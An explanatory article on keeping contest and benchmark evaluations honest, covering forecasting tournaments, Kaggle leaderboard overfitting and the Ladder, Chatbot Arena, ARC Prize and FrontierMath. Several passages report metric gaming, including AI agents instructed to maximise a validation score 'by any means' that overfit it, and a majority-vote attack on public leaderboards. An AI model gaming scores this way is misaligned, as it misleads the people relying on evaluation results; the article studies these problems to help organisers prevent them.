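| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the Pros gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% more. The Pros' remaining lead and the bots' improvement between spring and summer are both far too small to distinguish from luck. The change since mid-2025 is much larger and is the clearest sign of progress in the series.

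The close result in spring doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. As with Axelrod's programs, counting wins would have given a different result from counting points.

Individual results favoured the Pros more. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots helped only up to a point. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. The M-competitions' lesson about combining forecasts apparently holds only if the forecasts are reasonably good.

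The ranking among the bots is less certain. In spring, the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points a question, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them from the others. It ranks bots by total points instead of average points because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. One bot that answered 51 questions had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st. Using totals reduces the effect of luck, but the ranking then partly measures how reliably a bot submits its forecasts.

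Some bot makers also found a way to gain points without forecasting better. A few questions asked for a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but the scoring system treated the answer as continuous. Bots could put all their probability on the whole numbers, producing what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Human forecasters couldn't easily do the same, because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. When Metaculus noticed the trick, it converted the questions to a type that scores whole numbers properly. So even a proper scoring rule can be exploited if the form of the question doesn't match the event.

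Another benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar overall result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the top systems may be copying prediction market prices, and that many of the questions can be answered by looking up records. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But copying is a serious concern wherever entrants can see other people's forecasts, which is a good reason to hide them, as Metaculus did with the Pros' forecasts.

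### What cooperation contests can borrow

Organisers of cooperation contests could adopt Metaculus's way of choosing a team with little change. To measure how good the best agents are, they can use one set of scenarios to find them and another to score them. Otherwise, the winner's score will probably overstate its skill, because it includes the luck that helped it win.

Repeated seasons are just as useful, particularly if some entrants stay the same. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use much the same short prompt every season with different language models. The best of them came second out of 96 in mid-2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, even with a newer model. Metaculus could therefore tell that the other bot makers had improved by doing more than using better models. A cooperation contest could enter the same few reference agents each year to check whether other entrants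 are improving.

It is harder to get many independent questions in a cooperation contest than in a forecasting tournament. Forecasting organisers can ask about aircraft, elections and the weather in the same week, and Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be linked. A cooperation contest can easily run thousands of matches, but matches against the same five background agents test much the same abilities. An entrant that misjudges one of those agents will probably do so in every match against it, so the number of different partners and situations matters more than the number of matches.

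Entrants can gamble for first place in a cooperation contest too. Suppose nine cautious agents would each earn 2.6 points a round with any hidden partners. A tenth would earn 3.0 if most of the partners turn out to be trusting, which has a 40% chance, and 1.5 otherwise. This risky agent would win the contest 40% of the time, so an entrant who wanted only the prize would submit it, even though its average of 2.1 points makes it the worst of the ten at cooperating.

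The ELF lottery is the wrong remedy in a cooperation contest because it subtracts the other entrants' average score from one's own. That is harmless in forecasting, where entrants cannot change one another's scores, but in a game it gives each player a reason to make the others do worse. With two players and Axelrod's payoffs, mutual cooperation would be worth 3 − 3 = 0, the same as mutual defection, while exploiting a cooperator would be worth 5 − 0 = 5. The scores would no longer reflect the mutual gains that the contest was supposed to measure.

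Paying each entrant a fixed amount per point avoids this problem. The risky agent would then earn less on average than the cautious ones, so entrants would have no financial reason to submit it. Paying per point would also discourage secret teams like Southampton's, because a leader and a helper earn fewer points in total than two programs that cooperate with each other.

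## How does repeated feedback wear out a hidden test set?

Kaggle splits its test data into a public and a private part for much the same reason that Metaculus chose its bot team on one set of questions and scored it on another. Entrants submit predictions for every test item without knowing which ones count towards the public leaderboard. In the Photo Quality Prediction contest, for example, Kaggle used 3,600 of the 12,000 test items for the public leaderboard and kept the other 8,400 for the private one. Two hundred teams made 1,785 valid submissions, each scored on the same 3,600 items. Kaggle kept the answers secret, but every score revealed a little about them.

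### What a score gives away

Suppose that every item in a contest of this size is a yes-or-no question, and the score is the share of correct answers. An entrant who changes one answer and resubmits can learn the correct answer if the item is public, because the score moves by 1/3,600, or 0.028 percentage points, and Kaggle has typically reported scores precisely enough to show this. Few people would collect answers one at a time, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit, but ordinary trial and error also reveals some information about the answers.

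An entrant who guesses at random will get about 50% right. The standard error, the typical variation in a score due to luck, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,600) for the 3,600 public items, or about 0.8 percentage points. The best of 1,785 independent sets of guesses will usually be about 3.4 standard errors above average, which is a public score of nearly 53%. Its expected score on the private items is still 50%. Real entrants don't guess at random, but they do choose among many models of similar quality, and the best public score is usually due partly to luck.

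Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt show in *The Ladder* how an entrant could do much better by combining lucky guesses:

- Submit many sets of random answers.
- Keep the sets that score better than 50%.
- For each item, choose the answer that most of these sets give.

With 1,785 submissions, the entrant keeps about 890 sets, which are right on about 50.7% of the public items on average. A majority vote among those sets is right on about 65% of the public items. The entrant has not looked at the data, and the combined answers are still right on only 50% of the private items. The attack's advantage is roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of public items. Rounding the scores prevents the attack only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.7 percentage points here.

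The private leaderboard keeps such an entrant from winning, but public scores can still mislead honest entrants who use them to decide which model to keep. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one Kaggle entrant's record. The entrant's best model on the private leaderboard scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public one. The model with the best public score, 0.856, scored 0.832 on the private leaderboard, so choosing by public score would have meant discarding the better model.

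### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reveals less. The organisers first choose a margin, η. When a submission arrives, they work out its error rate on the public items. If this beats the displayed error by more than η, they display the new figure, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise they repeat the old one. Here is an invented example with a margin of one percentage point:

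| Submission | Error on the public items | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 28% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 28% |

The entrant cannot tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first, or that the third was worse. That makes it much harder to sort random guesses into good and bad ones.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed error will very probably stay within a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true error of the best submission so far, even if entrants base every submission on all earlier scores. The logarithm grows slowly, so extra submissions raise this bound only slightly. The proof works because the displayed error can improve only about 1/η times, which limits the number of different histories an entrant could see. A large enough test set will be accurate for all of them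 at once.

But the guarantee is weak in a contest of realistic size. With 3,600 items and 1,785 submissions, the full formula ensures with 95% confidence only that the displayed error is within about 23 percentage points of the true error. For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They have no proof for this version, but they tested it in a simulation with 4,000 public items. The majority-vote attack badly misled an ordinary leaderboard but had only a small effect on the Ladder, even after they adapted the attack to it.

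Blum and Hardt also recalculated the Photo Quality leaderboards with the Ladder. A few entries in the top ten changed places, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So the Ladder would have done little harm in a normal contest, but this comparison can't show that it would have helped, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. Luck was a bigger problem than overfitting, since even with 8,400 private items, Blum and Hardt could distinguish the public leader from only two of the next nine submissions.

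The Ladder protects small test sets less well. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, attacked it in a simulated medical contest with 120 patients, split about equally into training, public and final sets. Each patient had 1,000 measurements, none related to the outcome. The attacker submitted one model per measurement, noted which measurement last improved the displayed score, then tried adding each of the others to it, and so on. After ten rounds, the public error was about 0.4, when a model that had learned nothing should score about 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would also have stopped it.

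Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the problem by showing an average over random resamples of the public data instead of the exact score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also adds randomness and proves a somewhat better guarantee. But every version involves the trade-off that *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes. Entrants learn almost nothing from the leaderboard if the margin is too large, and they can easily overfit if it is too small.

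### Why Kaggle entrants overfit so little

Some Kaggle contests have drawn tens of thousands of submissions, which could make their public leaderboards badly wrong. Roelofs et al. compared every submission's public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants were mostly tuning to the public items, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off.

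In most contests the two scores rose together. Thirty-four contests used plain accuracy as the score, and in 29 of these the average gap was within about two percentage points. The public score was too low about as often as it was too high. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was typically less than one point.

A more sensitive test did find signs of overfitting. Roelofs et al. calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce gaps as large as the real ones. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, unusually large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which came before any feedback. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the gaps were too small to change the broad results. With hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

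The other five accuracy contests had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test data. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. The other three had a public set of 90 items or private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs et al. suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. The table shows why size matters so much, using 1,785 random submissions and yes-or-no items:

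| Public items | Standard error of one score | Best single guess | Majority-vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249,344 (the largest of the four contests by submissions) | 0.1 points | 50.3% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 51.7% | 59% |
| 3,600 | 0.8 | 52.8% | 65% |
| 90 | 5.3 | 68% | 99% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 74% | Nearly 100% |

A determined attacker could still do well with a test set of 3,600 items, so size cannot be the whole explanation, and entrants' behaviour must help too. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves. Other researchers point out that entrants' models resemble one another. A thousand models that make nearly the same mistakes offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand independent guesses.

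Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that good strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent develop models on eight tasks, using scores from a hidden validation set. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A third agent saw only this summary and the training data, yet built models that were nearly as good. A summary that short can hold very little information about thousands of hidden answers, so the strategy's success could not have depended much on memorising them.

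### The Higgs contest

In 2014, physicists ran a Kaggle contest in which nearly 2,000 people tried to separate simulated collisions that produced a Higgs boson from other collisions. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that the leader on the public leaderboard, Lubos Motl's team, dropped to eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting settings semi-automatically to raise its score.

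Entrants had to choose a confidence cut-off above which their program would label a collision a Higgs event. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin plot each team's score against the share of background collisions that passed the cut-off. The curve for Motl's team had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing on the private data. The curve for the winner, Gabor Melis, was much flatter. Melis credited careful use of nested cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting aside different parts of the training data, some to tune a model and others to check it. This let Melis judge models without relying on the public leaderboard.

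The organisers had held back more than 500,000 collisions, far more than the minimum that Roelofs et al. suggest. But the score depended mostly on a program's most confident predictions, which covered relatively few collisions, so the effective test set was probably much smaller. The top ten scores were also close, so a small drop could move an entrant down several places. When researchers resampled the private leaderboard results, Melis's first place was secure, but second and third could have swapped.

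### More recent contests

Bönisch and Losaria measured the gap between public and private scores in Kaggle contests up to 2025. For each contest, they averaged the size of the gap across entrants and divided that average by the range of public scores. The result was usually 5–10%, which they consider good. It was much higher in Optiver's stock-price contest and in a 2021 contest to predict a brain tumour's genetic type from scans. The tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from guessing.

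The 5–10% figure measures overfitting only indirectly. Bönisch and Losaria ignore whether each gap is positive or negative, so luck adds to the average instead of cancelling out. One very bad submission can also widen the range and make the other gaps look smaller. Roelofs et al. keep the sign of each gap, so their results are better evidence about overfitting, but they cover only contests up to 2019.

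Since then, entrants have begun using AI agents that can try far more ideas than a person can. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents only scores, or one bit indicating whether a model had improved, the agents overfitted little. They then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. An organiser should therefore prevent agents from accessing the hidden data and return only a score.

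Other evidence is less reassuring. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) tested four systems that improve programs by trial and error on programming contest problems. Two of the systems overfitted on at least 30% of their scored problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite improving on the public ones. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents entered past Kaggle contests. Choosing each agent's final submission by its true test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The best of several test scores is usually a lucky one, so the loss from overfitting was probably smaller than that gain.

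### The best of 27 chatbots

An entrant can also benefit from feedback without revising anything in response, by entering many versions and publishing the best score. This is the main complaint about Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings that predict how often one chatbot will beat another.

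In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and that the one version it made public took second place. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a chatbot, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other chatbots between them. Two different versions of a larger chatbot were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine other chatbots between them.

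LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so luck could explain the gap. In LMArena's simulation, luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. New votes after a chatbot's release gradually remove this advantage, because they don't depend on the luck that got the version chosen. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

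A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical chatbots would be overrated by about 14. But most companies test versions that really differ, so a company that can choose from 27 has an advantage over one that enters a single version, even without luck. LMArena replies that any company may test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some entrants knew private testing was available. The blogger Willison objected that LMArena's first response ignored the incentive to test dozens of versions and hide the lower scores.

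A version that Arena's voters prefer may not be better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data and raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble Arena, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself, because the test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs Arena and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own chatbots.

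Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its chatbot's score would be marked provisional until the chatbot received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would largely correct a score that was high by luck, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions a company had tried.

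### When the Kaggle result should carry over

Roelofs et al. found little overfitting in contests that mostly had thousands of independent test items, a random split between public and private data, and a final ranking based on items on which entrants had received no feedback. A cooperation contest can easily meet the last condition, but it has tens of scenarios instead of thousands of items. Melting Pot had 51 held-out scenarios and Concordia had 14, and running each scenario more often would not make up for having so few. The contest with 4,000 brain recordings had the same weakness because the recordings came from only seven people.

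Bertran and colleagues' formula illustrates how the margin of error depends on the size of the test set. They allowed up to 50 submissions, showed only whether each one improved on the best so far, and used 5,000 validation items. After seven improvements, the score was reliable to within 4.7 percentage points. With 50 items, the margin would be ten times as wide, or 47 points. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of reasoning puzzles, ran into this problem with its private set of 100 tasks. By 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on them, and according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

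A small private set also makes overfitting hard to detect. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, studied a leaderboard for search programs with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The top program came first in 91% of resamples of the public queries. On the private queries, its expected rank was between third and sixth, depending on the measure and on who had judged the results. Craswell and colleagues think overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop, and the institution behind the program had submitted only twice. With 45 queries, a drop of a few places can easily be luck. If the public leader of a cooperation contest finished fifth on a similarly small private set, the organisers would also struggle to tell overfitting from luck.

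The Ladder would not help much with so few scenarios. Suppose the difference in score between two versions of an agent has a standard deviation of 0.5 points a round across scenarios. The Ladder's margin of one standard error would then be 0.07 points with 50 scenarios and 0.13 with 14. That margin would hide many real improvements, and entrants could still overfit to the ones the Ladder revealed.

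A separate set of scenarios for the final ranking is a better safeguard. Reporting one overall score also reveals less than reporting a score for each scenario, which might show an entrant where the defectors are. If entrants must practise on the final scenarios, a strict limit on submissions helps. The best of five equally good versions will look about 1.2 standard errors better than it is, compared with 3.4 for the best of 1,785. Roelofs et al. doubt that such limits make much difference on Kaggle, where the standard error is often a fraction of a percentage point, but the limits could decide who wins a contest with 14 scenarios.

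## How long can scenarios stay secret from one round to the next?

A separate set of scenarios for the final ranking only helps while entrants don't know what is in it. Entrants can learn a little about it from leaderboard scores, but a test can also leak through sponsors, the companies whose models are tested, or publication. Organisers have tried asking about future events, writing new tasks for each round, running entries on their own machines, and keeping one set of tasks secret for years.

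### Questions about the future and tasks for a single round

Forecasting questions are the most secure because their answers don't exist yet. Their secrecy has held up well, except when an answer was already partly available, which Good Judgment complained was the case with ForecastBench. But organisers have to wait for the results, can't control how hard the questions turn out to be, and can use each question only once.

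The General Game Playing competition, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2005, instead gave entrants games they had never seen, so they couldn't prepare a strategy for any particular one. Each program received the rules shortly before the match, in a formal language entrants already knew, and had a limited time to analyse them before playing. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It mainly worked by simulating many games from the current position and favouring the moves that turned out well, which requires only the rules. Winning three times on new games is good evidence of general skill, at least for games that can be written in that language.

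The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, used simple arcade games. Entrants practised on ten public games and could test their programs on ten hidden ones through a server. Another ten games determined the final ranking. The first winner won only about half of its final games, so the new games were a real test. A shared description language made new games fairly easy to write.

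### Running entries offline

In Kaggle's code contests, entrants submit a program, which Kaggle runs on its own machines without internet access. The entrants never receive the test questions, and the program can't look up answers or send the questions out.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, ran entries offline on new problems. For its first progress prize, in 2024, entrants could use only openly available models released before the contest began. A model can't have trained on problems written after its release. The winning team, Numina, solved 29 of the 50 problems in the final set.

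Running programs offline doesn't help if entrants can get the answers elsewhere. In a 2019 Kaggle contest, entrants predicted how quickly animals on the website PetFinder.my would be adopted. The winning team had collected answers from the website and hidden them, encoded, in a data file that its program loaded. The program used them for only some of the animals, which kept its score believable. Kaggle disqualified the team in 2020, after another entrant, Benjamin Minixhofer, found the hidden answers while helping PetFinder use the winning code.

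### ARC Prize's guarded tasks

ARC Prize began in 2024 with 100 private tasks that had not changed since 2019 and that three earlier contests had already used. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing the second version of the test, explains how entrants could use changes in their scores to infer what the hidden tasks were like.

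There is little direct evidence of how much this happened. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that when the organisers retested the 2020 winning program on a new hidden set, it scored 17%, compared with about 20% on the original private tasks. With sets of about 100 tasks, luck could easily explain that difference. The program also dates from before entrants had received most of the 10,000 scores, so its result is weak evidence about later entries.

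Secrecy couldn't stop programs from solving many of the old tasks by brute force. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, although no single entry solved more than 20%. All of these entries used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. A program that solves a task this way may not need the kind of reasoning the organisers wanted to measure.

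In 2025, ARC Prize replaced the old tasks. The new version has 120 "semi-private" tasks for the live leaderboard and 120 fully private ones for the final ranking (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry reached 91.25% in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85%. Teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two 2026 contests, nearly ten times the number of scores that had worried the organisers in 2024. Chen's result came from an offline run on the hidden tasks (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so tuning to the live leaderboard can't easily explain it.

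### Companies that see the questions

The most capable commercial models run only on their makers' servers, so organisers testing them have to send the questions to those companies. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak, which is why it calls this test set semi-private.

Measures that keep test questions secret can also affect scores. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land gives three likely reasons for the gap: the hidden tasks were new to the system, OpenAI's service was unstable during the official run, and OpenAI's no-retention mode, which kept the tasks secret, disables tool use.

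Companies also change their data retention terms. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic now lets business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. If an organiser makes a retention rule a condition of entry, the list of eligible models may change between rounds.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Models are more likely to have trained on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap could mean the semi-private tasks are leaking. But the gap will also shrink if models become good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets.

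The comparison is also imprecise. ARC Prize accepts outside entries on the second version only if the two scores are within three percentage points. If an entry would solve 75% of such tasks in the long run and each set is a random sample of 120, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 5.6 points. An honest entry would therefore fail the three-point limit more often than not. Matching the sets for difficulty would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

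### A sponsor with the answers

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

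Critics objected that contributors should have known whom they were helping, and that outsiders could no longer treat the score as a result on a hidden test. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

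The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI may have used much more computing power in that earlier test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. But a company with the answers can benefit without training on them, for example by scoring many versions of a model and choosing the best. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, so the access damaged the benchmark's credibility whether or not OpenAI misused it. Epoch later withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, and those problems allow a cleaner test.

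ARC Prize also takes money from AI companies, but it names its donors, and sponsorship gives them no access to hidden tasks. But a donor may also run a model that ARC Prize tests. In that case, the donor's servers receive the semi-private tasks, and the ban on sponsor access depends on the retention agreement.

### When the hidden tasks resemble the public ones

Training data can help a model with hidden tasks even if none of them has leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company can have a model invent new tasks like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions automatically, and then train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks. If the hidden tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, few of them will then be unfamiliar to the model.

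The Foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC, yet its reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC tasks. It doesn't show that the hidden tasks had leaked, since the colour code is public.

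The Foundation concludes that hidden tasks should differ in kind from anything public. For the third version, it set up a studio to build small turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover. It also tested whether the games were different enough. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. Two games with 100-line solutions would fail this test if a single 100-line program solved both. Organisers of a cooperation contest could check whether one simple strategy does well in scenarios meant to test different abilities.

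Making the two sets less alike also makes leaks harder to detect. The public games in the third version are harder than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 15 points between scores on the two sets, up from three for the second version.

### Publishing the scenarios

Researchers need the scenarios and code to check a contest's result. Knight and colleagues found the bug in Champion's 1980 program only because its code had survived. Nobody can rerun the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Smith and colleagues made Concordia much easier to check by releasing the scenarios, the evaluation scripts, the exact version of the software and the entrants' agents, so anyone who runs the same language model can try to reproduce the results.

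Concordia's 14 held-out scenarios are no longer secret. Future entrants can practise on them, and developers may unintentionally train future language models on them. The organisers can still offer them for practice or use them to compare old agents with new ones, but they need new scenarios for the final ranking.

Organisers can also publish only part of a test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) released about 20% of its questions, chosen to represent the whole set. This lets readers judge what the questions are like, but not whether the hidden ones contain errors. For a contest held in rounds, publishing everything after each round seems better, provided the organisers have the resources to write new scenarios. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the scenario files before the deadline. Once the files are released, anyone can use the fingerprint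 to check that the organisers did not change them after seeing the entries.

### Unseen tasks can still mislead

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They arranged 544 questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants.

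Some drop is unavoidable under such a strict rule, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in earlier tests, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. But the questions were new, so the high single-try scores were unlikely to come from memorised answers, and those scores still overstated the models' reliability.

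A cooperation contest could run each hidden scenario in several versions, with different names, player positions or currencies. A single run might not reveal that an agent bargains well only when it moves first. These variants would test reliability, but four versions of each of 14 scenarios would not be as broad a test as 56 unrelated scenarios.

The software around a model can matter even more than the wording of a task. ARC Prize tests models on the third version of its puzzles with two setups, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best score on the semi-private games with each harness, and Faisal reports the figures for two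 newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

The adapter behind the higher GPT-6 score contains no solutions and mainly helps the model keep track of its own work, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the adapter for that score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understated an earlier model's ability. The standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's tools.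 Entrants in a contest like Concordia write the code that handles an agent's memory, so organisers need to decide in advance how much of this help to allow.

A test can also become too easy within months, even without a known leak. The best models scored below 1% on the third version when it appeared in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% by September. ARC Prize aims to release a new version roughly every year, and Faisal reports that it plans the next for early 2027.

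### What a cooperation contest needs to hide

A cooperation contest could hide the setting, the partners or the rule that generates the scenarios. Whether to hide the setting depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Melting Pot's entrants knew its four worlds, which is reasonable for measuring how well agents deal with unfamiliar partners. Organisers who also want to measure how agents handle unfamiliar situations have to hide the settings, since new times and places within a known setting may not be unfamiliar enough.

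Hiding the partners is more important. Graaskamp's program checked whether its partner was playing Tit for Tat, and an entrant who knew the organisers' background agents could write a similar check for each of them. Organisers can write new agents every round or use the entrants' own, as Concordia did in part of its final evaluation. The entrants' agents are the nearest equivalent to a forecasting question about the future, because nobody, including staff and sponsors, can know the full set of entries before the deadline. However, using them brings back the risk of secret teams.

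The generating rule is the hardest to keep secret, because organisers want to reuse it and entrants can infer it from the public scenarios. Suppose every scenario combines one of five settings, three group sizes, six kinds of partner and the two modes, resident and visitor, which gives only 180 combinations. An entrant who worked out the lists could practise on all of them, so hiding which 14 count would make little difference.

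Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key, because a key is much easier to replace than a whole system. A contest can do the same by publishing the rule that generates its scenarios, drawing new ones each round and keeping only those draws secret. This works if the scenarios are so varied that practising on them amounts to learning to cooperate, much as CadiaPlayer's makers had to build a program that could play any game written in the competition's language. If the rule is too narrow for that, the organisers should hide it too, and shouldn't expect it to stay secret for more than one round.

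## What has RoboCup gained by changing its rules every year?

RoboCup's organisers keep their tests new mostly by changing the rules every year rather than by keeping the tests secret. They publish the rules in advance, but a team that has perfected a narrow trick may find it useless at the next event. The drawback is that scores from different years measure different things, which makes it hard to tell whether the robots are improving.

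### Leagues, committees and the 2026 merger

A group of university professors founded RoboCup in 1996, and it now has many leagues. In the football leagues, teams enter wheeled robots, humanoid robots or, in the simulation leagues, programs that play on a virtual field. RoboCupRescue robots search for disaster victims, and RoboCup@Home robots do household tasks. According to *RoboCup@Home* (Iocchi, Holz and colleagues, 2015), the football teams elect technical committees from their members, and each year these committees study the matches and write new rules to make the contest harder and more attractive.

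A team from Tsinghua University won the main humanoid title at the 2025 event in Brazil. *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the team won again the next year in Incheon. That event drew 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to *2026机器人世界杯收官* (Chen, 2026).

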